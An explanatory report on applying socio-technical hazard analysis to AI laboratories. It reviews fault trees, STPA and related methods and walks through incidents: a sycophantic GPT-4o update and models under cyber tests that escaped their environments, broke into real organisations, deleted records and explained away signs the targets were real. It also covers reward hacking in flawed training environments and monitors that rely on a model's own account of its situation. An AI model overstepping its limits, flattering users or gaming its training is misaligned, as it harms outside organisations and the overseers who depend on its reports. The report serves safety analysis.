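# Socio-technical hazard analysis of AI development organisations

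## What is socio-technical hazard analysis, and why apply it to an AI laboratory?

Socio-technical hazard analysis is a family of methods for working out, in advance, how an organisation and its technology could together cause harm. Hazard analysis developed in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, where engineers learned that not every accident is caused by a broken part. The methods are called "socio-technical" because analysts treat people, organisation and technology as one system whose parts affect one another, so they examine staffing rules and alarm settings as well as software.

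An AI laboratory here means a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies also use their own models internally as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues for analysing the people and AI agents in a laboratory as one system. It focuses on loss of control inside the company, where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. Testing a model can reveal a good deal about the model, but not whether a reviewer has more code to read than time to read it, or whether an alert will arrive after the damage. The argument can now be checked against a real accident in July 2026, when agents under test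 at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The basic terms

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six for an AI laboratory, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. Proprietary information would include a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

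Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a hazard as a state of the system that, in the worst-case environment, leads to a loss. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that this definition keeps designers' attention on states that the system should never enter and that they have some power to prevent. International risk standards instead use the word for a property or condition that can itself cause harm; *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives high voltage and pathogens as examples. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is the state in which a pathogen's freezer is unsealed, rather than the pathogen itself. Similarly, a very capable model is not in itself a hazard, but having one behind safeguards that do not match its capabilities or autonomy is. Carlucci and colleagues include this state in their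 list of hazards. A laboratory could remain in it for months without harm.

A function is an activity that the system needs, whoever or whatever performs it. Code review is a function, and at a laboratory a person, an AI model and automated tests may each do part of it. A coupling exists when one function uses, or is governed by, what another produces. For example, safety staff choose the score at which a monitor raises an alert, so policy-setting and monitoring are coupled, and a change in policy alters the monitoring even if the monitor itself stays the same.

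A handover is the passing of work, information or responsibility from one person, shift, team or company to another. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a quick handover from machine to person during an incident in September 2026. A model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in OpenAI's DNS settings (DNS is the system that turns website names into addresses). The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The handover took three minutes, measured from the alert to when a human responder began to look at it.

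Normal variability is the ordinary variation in how well and how promptly people perform a function, without any failure. For example, the responder might take three minutes on one day and twelve on another, both within what the team expects. Similarly, a reviewer may read a short change line by line in the morning and skim a long one before going home, and the log will record both as completed reviews.

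Work-as-imagined is work as documents and managers describe it, and work-as-done is work as people carry it out. According to Anthropic's published account, humans review code before it enters the shared codebases, with help from an AI reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues note that, according to the same document, the AI-assisted review mainly concerns infrastructure code, because research code reaches the main codebase less consistently. A flow chart with a single "review" box would therefore be more accurate for infrastructure code than for research code. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents to work from, and they acknowledge that their own model describes work-as-imagined.

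### A laboratory as a set of functions

Seven functions recur in what follows.

| Function | What happens in it | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers run the computation that turns data and feedback into a model | Evaluation, then use inside and outside the company |
| Evaluation | Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and tends to do | Policy-setting and decisions on release |
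| Shared tooling | Platform teams supply computing power, network access, logs and sandboxes (restricted environments in which agents run) | Every other function |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, read what agents do; people look at a small share | Incident response and code review |
| Code review | Tests, AI reviewers and people decide whether a change enters the codebase | Shared tooling and training, which run on that code |
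| Policy-setting | Safety staff and managers fix permissions, alert thresholds and review rules | Every other function |
| Incident response | Staff investigate alerts and reports, stop runs and repair damage | Policy-setting and shared tooling |

Public documents give some idea of the scale. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's March 2026 account, which describes a monitor that covered about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic with a 30-minute delay, and roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. At Anthropic, automated filters reduced the material for human review to about thirty summaries a week. Anthropic also wrote that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Californian law requires a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24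 hours if the threat is imminent.

Unlike a refinery, an AI laboratory uses its own product in its operations. Carlucci and colleagues' model of a generic laboratory has fifteen controllers, which are people or mechanisms that give commands or enforce limits. Six are human, four are pieces of infrastructure such as sandboxes, and five are AI systems that classify, monitor or review. If an agent and its monitor come from the same training process, they may share a blind spot that no inspection of either one alone would reveal.

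### Methods that look for failed components

The established methods of hazard analysis focus on parts that fail. In fault tree analysis, engineers put an undesired event at the top of a diagram and work backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Given a probability for each failure, they can calculate the probability of the undesired event. Event tree analysis works forwards from an initial event, through a series of yes-or-no branches, to its possible consequences.

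A made-up example shows how interactions make the calculation wrong. Suppose harmful code reaches production only if the automated tests, the human reviewer and the monitor all miss it, and each misses one harmful change in ten. If the misses are independent, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that in one week out of ten a single policy exception loosens all three checks, and each then misses half. The average becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about one in seventy-five, even though nothing has broken. Engineers who use fault trees know about this problem and add terms for common causes, but they can add only the causes they have already thought of.

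In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides the system into elements and records on a worksheet how each one can fail, why, and with what effect. Some teams also score each row for priority. "Reviewer approves harmful change" would be one row. But it is hard to place a case in which the volume of agent-written code doubles while the reviewer keeps working at an ordinary standard, because the reviewer has not failed.

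In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step of a process and asks what could make the step depart from the design intent. Applying HAZOP to monitoring could well turn up the late alert. But the method needs a design intent and, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, well-defined steps, and at an AI laboratory many steps are not defined until an agent decides what to do next.

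Bow-tie analysis puts the undesired event in the middle of a diagram, with causes and preventive controls on the left and consequences and reactive controls on the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, sketched one for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The preventive controls are network isolation and multi-party authentication, and the reactive controls are automated detection of copies and an incident response plan. The diagram takes little effort to make and is easy to show to a board. However, it represents causes as linear chains and leaves out any effect that one control has on another. It also needs an event to put in the middle, and a gradual loss of control may not include one.

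Some researchers consider fault trees and event trees useful despite these limits. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that nuclear power and aviation combine the two in probabilistic risk assessment, which uncovers large parts of the risk landscape. They want AI developers to break paths to harm into measurable steps in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues agree that this can work for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, because security researchers have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. For loss of control, they see no accepted way to divide the path into steps, no catastrophic cases from which to take frequencies, and tests of models' propensities that are still too immature to serve as inputs. The disagreement is therefore about whether analysts can write out the steps beforehand, and there is little reason to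 give up fault and event trees where they can.

Koessler and Schuett's review shows how researchers saw the field three years ago. They began with a leading risk standard, found more than 100 techniques across finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and kept ten. They excluded fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP as hardware techniques that might be too simple for risks with many interacting causes. Among the ten they kept, they suggested bow-tie analysis as the easy place to start and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that traces harm to inadequate control, for complex issues.

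Koessler and Schuett also excluded techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because AI companies seemed to have no routine task that could cause a catastrophe if an employee did it badly. This was a fair judgement in 2023, but they said it should change if employees came to oversee dangerous AI systems. Employees now do this routinely when they triage monitoring alerts and approve agents' commands and code.

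### Accidents without a broken part

The idea that ordinary work can produce an accident is older than AI laboratories. Its best-known form is in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system has what Perrow called interactive complexity when small failures can combine in ways that its operators don't foresee or understand at the time. Tight coupling adds speed and lack of slack to coupling as defined above, so that nobody can intervene between one step and the next. Perrow claimed that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Andrew Hopkins, also a sociologist, objected in "The Limits of Normal Accident Theory" (1999) that very few accidents fit the description and that Perrow had given no way to measure either property. The objection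 also applies to AI. An agent that acts in seconds under a monitor with a 30-minute delay looks tightly coupled, but there is no agreed scale for measuring how tightly.

Perrow's account is static because it locates the danger in the kind of system. In "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society" (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how danger can grow over time. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from unbearable workload, so everyday practice drifts towards accidents. His point about layered defences bears directly on laboratories. Weakening one layer has no visible effect because the others still hold, so under cost pressure the layers tend to wear away together. The theory's weakness is that investigators usually find out where the accident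 boundary lay only after someone has crossed it. Until they can measure the distance to it beforehand, almost any accident can look like the result of drift.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how people inside an organisation experience such a drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until they came to expect damage that the design was not supposed to allow. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that the people involved were following their organisation's rules. Perrow replied in a later edition of his own book that this cultural explanation leaves out power, since engineers had argued against the launch the night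 before and managers had overruled them. If Vaughan is right, a laboratory should watch for alerts that staff have learned to dismiss, whereas if Perrow is right, it should ask who can stop a training run when others want it finished.

Leveson turned this line of thought into engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that parts that all work as specified can still interact to cause an accident. In her account, control prevents accidents, meaning that someone or something must enforce limits on the system's behaviour. Accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the process no longer matches the process. Dobbe applies the point to AI, arguing that a predictive policing model that passes every fairness test can still contribute to discrimination if a biased police force uses it and the resulting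 arrests become the next training data. Leveson also built a method on this theory. Koessler and Schuett report that its inventors say it finds more causes than older techniques do, while critics reply that it may only find different ones.

In his 2012 book on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that even when every control works as designed, the normal variability of several coupled functions can combine into an outcome that nobody expected. He calls this functional resonance. The idea suits a laboratory whose reviewers, monitors and policies all vary a little. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a limit that matters more for AI than for most industries. Hollnagel assumed that variability comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and an agent that adapted its behaviour to get past a monitor would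 fall outside that assumption.

### How laboratories look for hazards now

AI laboratories publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will judge and limit the gravest risks of its models. Carlucci and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, worked from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The newer document has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according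 to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and no successor appears to be public yet.

These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Staff test what the model can do, using what are called model evaluations, and compare the results with the thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was therefore the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

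A threshold of this sort uses a measurement of the model as a proxy for the risk. Regulators of other dangerous technologies set limits on the harm itself. For comparison, Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule for airliners, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They also observe that many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover less systematically where and how people deploy them.

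How the companies decide which dangers to test for is less clear. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The standards require a procedure for finding risks, but the frameworks mostly start from a list of risks already chosen. Meta mentions workshops with outside experts to identify new ones. Several companies cite red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and threat modelling, in which analysts write out how an attacker might proceed. They generally don't explain how either exercise adds a risk to the list. Campos and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier versions. Experts inside the companies presumably do much of this work in discussion, and the published documents record little of it.

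OpenAI has moved some way towards the wider view since the Hugging Face accident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before public release. It also describes safety cases, which in other industries are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the training of models to want what their developers intend, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxing in the research phase. It describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others limit the harm.

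That is defence in depth, and Rasmussen described how it slowly decays. OpenAI says it assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access, which is the right thing to assess. To do it well, its reviewers would have to know which layers depend on the same staff, tooling or policy settings, and they cannot learn that from a model evaluation.

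## How have monitoring, handover and tooling combined to cause accidents at AI laboratories?

Laboratories have learned mostly from accidents how their safeguards depend on one another. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have a detailed public record: an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models, and a series of security tests in which AI models broke into real organisations. A fourth, OpenAI's Medicare portal case, matters here mainly for its dates. The companies wrote most of this record. Outsiders can usually confirm when something happened and what users saw, but they can seldom confirm a company's explanation of why it happened.

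### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, so even a few days exposed many people to the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations of hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

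OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is the main source on the causes. The problem began in training. OpenAI's engineers tune a model by having it write answers, rating them with several scores called reward signals, and adjusting the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. For each update, they test many small changes separately and then combine them. This update included changes to how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The addition was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited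 sycophancy.

The evaluations then gave mixed results. The standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each OpenAI model before release said this one felt slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

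Whoever decided on the launch had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease about the model's behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no formal rule for stopping a release on the grounds that experienced people disliked how the model behaved. The decision was also fairly routine, as the update was one of several within a year. OpenAI launched it and later said this was the wrong call.

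The most important coupling was probably between training and the A/B test. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fed the new reward signal and were also among the measures OpenAI used to judge the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore score well in the test because of that fault. This is an inference, since OpenAI writes only that the A/B tests lacked the right signals. If it is correct, the expert testers were the only check that could have caught the fault, and OpenAI discounted their evidence.

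The release, the complaints and the rollback are all public. The explanation is less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that the changes may have played a part. Confirming it would require retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which only OpenAI can do. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good. The second measure will probably matter more, because the next problem may also be one that no test covers.

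### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long ones | Engineers corrected the routing from 4 September |
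| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Engineers reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Engineers reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The first fault was very hard to detect with a test because it affected only about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. Suppose that Claude normally passes 80 per cent of a test's questions and that misrouting halves its chance of passing a question. The overall score then falls by 0.8 per cent of 40 points, or about a third of a point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point, and distinguishing so small a fall from chance would take around 60,000 questions. Anthropic adds that Claude often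 recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The company also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the misrouting took place.

Users noticed the problem before tests detected it, but at first staff could not tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and many more short requests began going to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted. A user whose first request went to a wrong server would probably stay there, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. Two other faults were causing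 different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

The load-balancing change and the routing fault interacted through shared tooling. The change was harmless by itself and the fault had been small for over three weeks, but together they made the problem twenty times larger. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change because Anthropic had no clear way to match reports against recent changes.

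Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Few customers would want looser rules, but the engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults. Anthropic has since promised tools for investigating users' reports while keeping the privacy controls.

The compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the software on one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable next word. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected what they took to be the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. That fault came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Removing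 a patch once its cause is gone is ordinary good practice, but a reviewer of the August change would have needed to know what else the patch was doing, and apparently nobody did.

Anthropic published enough technical detail, including some code, for specialists to judge whether the faults are plausible. It measured the percentages itself. Some users had suspected the company of lowering quality to save money, and outsiders have only its word that it did not. An earlier notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, had already described problems as resolved. But Anthropic reversed one of the changes for another model on 12 September and finished repairing the routing on 18 September.

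### The security tests at Irregular

Several AI laboratories use Irregular, an outside security company, to test how well their models can hack. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the model must break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The laboratories turn off the safeguards that their public models carry, to find out the most the model could do. This is reasonable if the test network has no connection to the outside world, but in 2026 some of Irregular's test environments did have one, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered the systems of real organisations. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, which alone does not show that a Google model was involved.

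Anthropic made the first disclosure in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding three incidents that affected three organisations. In one, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported that the model in the database incident had also deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned. OpenAI (2026) described a similar incident in August, in an account of its third-party tests. Meta's incident is the least documented. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta acknowledges that its model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another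 Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| From April | Three other Claude models do the same in separate tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' attack on Hugging Face |
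| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July – 5 August | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclose their incidents in turn |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

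At least some of the test environments were therefore open to the internet over about six months. Anthropic investigated only because of an accident at another company.

Responsibility for isolating the network is less clear than the press statements suggest. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which suggests that both companies had agreed on a closed network and somebody set it up wrongly. Anthropic also called it a misconfiguration, but wrote of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular too, which suggests that they may have had different networks in mind. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some support to the second reading. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers.

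Irregular built the environment, and the laboratories decided to run models there without safeguards. That decision was safe only if Irregular's settings kept the network closed, but at the handover each laboratory received an assumption about those settings instead of a test result. In their accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular name nobody whose job was to confirm that the network was closed before a run began. Anthropic says that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a good attitude to repairs but does not settle who should have checked. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter questioning, among other things, how Meta authorises reduced safeguards for evaluations. That question is a good place to start, because the laboratory chooses to accept the risk.

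The open internet connection went unnoticed for several ordinary reasons. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, so anyone reading the record would expect a model to describe a real company as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks for this, but its engineers missed the site because it was little known. They were also working fast, typically completing thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Monitoring was difficult because a hacking test consists entirely of suspicious activity. Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either.

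Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, which was unlikely to reveal the rare bad runs. Its first search found six among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them, and an even chance would have required a sample of about 16,000. In hazard analysis terms, the hazard was a model without safeguards on an open network. It could exist in every run of a badly configured test, although the loss occurred in very few. Irregular and the laboratories relied on monitoring to find these rare losses, when testing the network connection before each test would have been much easier and could have found the hazard.

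A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is a useful comparison. According to OpenAI, the institute began a cyber test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from two laboratories went beyond the test's scope. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Staff may have been more likely to watch the connection because they knew it was open, although a single case is weak evidence.

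The accounts also disagree about how widespread the fault was. Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic wrote that its three original incidents each involved a different scenario. The Record noted that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. Anthropic's first count was wrong because it had searched the records quickly with an AI agent, which missed some of them. Staff found the gap while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity.

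Anthropic also revised its view of the models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun the models from midway through the incidents, with altered evidence, and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured in July by a research model that stopped once it recognised a real target, but that model continued in most of the reruns.

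Such a mistake can pass from a model to its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors is an AI model that reads records of agents' work afterwards. Anthropic tested whether this monitor would have caught the incident that worried the company most, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. Its judgement therefore depended on the model's own account of its situation.

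Part of the cause may lie in a release decision much like OpenAI's. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic gave their preference more weight than the test results and released it, but now regards leaving out the practice tasks as a mistake. OpenAI had also released the version that people enjoyed using, after giving good numbers more weight than testers' unease.

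### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also built an automated monitor that watches tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

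Anthropic has also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They should verify the network settings before every evaluation, state which systems are in scope, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor each run continuously. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. This small change is good because the instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network and the model does have access. According to Semafor, Irregular went further and cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. By Irregular's own argument, this will make some tests less realistic, so laboratories may learn less about what an attacker could do with their models.

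The accident also exposed a gap in the company-wide security drive that Anthropic had begun in April. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It now says that the drive missed evaluations, especially those at third parties. During the drive, a contractor was running Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards on an open network.

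The August post also describes a problem inside Anthropic. The company trains its models partly on practice tasks, called environments, which software scores. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can earn a good score by cheating, and may learn to cheat more widely. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person then had to judge each one. By spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In April Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged over 10 per cent of those in use. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, so a flawed environment that the monitors had caught stayed in training longer than it should have.

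No one has shown whether training in flawed environments contributed to the incidents at Irregular. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, the model attacked outside systems in simulations and misbehaved more than any publicly available model in the comparison. The experiment supports a general link between flawed environments and reckless behaviour, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's findings would be more credible than Anthropic's own two accounts, which already differ.

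### OpenAI's Medicare portal case

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In OpenAI's Medicare portal case, the access occurred on 18 June 2026 and was discovered in August. The government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least 44 of those days passed before the discovery, and between 10 and 40 passed after it.

The first interval concerns monitoring. OpenAI had recognised the GPT-4o problem within three days, but millions of people were using that model and could complain about it. The second interval concerns the handover from the company to the government. For comparison, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after identifying its incidents. OpenAI may have needed the extra time to establish what had happened, or it may have been slow to decide who should be told. The dates do not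 show which explanation is right, or which function should have raised the alarm in June.

### METR's count of agent incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and says it adds new ones as it finds them. It scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deceptiveness, which covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence (METR, 2026). Both are present in 25 of the incidents.

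The figure of 44 counts only known cases. It is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen, because METR does not have a total number of agent runs to divide it by, and a company that monitors its agents more closely will have more incidents to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same figure for METR's May report, so the count may not include the summer's accidents.

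The list also selects cases by what the agent did. The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's server faults would not qualify, because no agent acted against its user. The incidents at Irregular are borderline, since the models were pursuing the task the testers had set. A laboratory could therefore have serious problems with monitoring or handovers without adding any cases to the list. METR's proposal for independent investigations, as The Decoder reports it, would give outside researchers access to the models, complete records and training data, and let them interview staff. In a case like Irregular's, investigators could use the interviews to find out who was supposed to check the network.

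## How do control-based methods find hazards in a laboratory's organisation?

Analysts use control-based methods to find gaps in an organisation before an accident, such as having nobody assigned to check the network before a test. The companies' accounts of the tests at Irregular named nobody with that job. Analysts draw the organisation as a set of controllers and work out which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances. Then they look for reasons why someone might give a dangerous command or fail to give a necessary one.

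These methods are based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it with a case from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves even though no part of them had failed. The ferries could not run normally until enough tow trucks arrived.

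STAMP is the theory behind the main methods, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies it to accidents that might happen, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to accidents that have happened. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) applies the same ideas to a written description of how people intend to run a system.

All control-based methods use the control loop described in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). A controller sends commands to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The feedback shapes the controller's process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the process. The controller's control algorithm uses those beliefs to choose the next command.

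The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a control loop can fail while its parts work. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the lander touched the ground. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors briefly signalled a touchdown. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at roughly 80 kilometres an hour. The sensors and software both met their specifications, but the software's process model was wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) points out that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running unless there was a landing signal at that moment. The safety assessment, which had relied on methods that look for failures, missed this gap.

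### Losses and hazards for an internal coding agent

In the first step of STPA, analysts decide which losses to prevent, where the system ends, and which hazards could lead to those losses. Carlucci and colleagues did this for a generic laboratory whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the laboratory's codebase and run commands on the laboratory's systems.

The analysis uses a laboratory reconstructed from companies' publications, legislation and research on controlling AI agents, so the laboratory does not represent any one company. It secures its model weights, monitors its agents and keeps at least some of them in sandboxes. People normally approve code before it enters shared codebases, and employees can report worrying behaviour. The aim is therefore to find hazards that remain with these safeguards in place.

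The six losses are:

- proprietary information
- integrity with respect to the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal standing
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code

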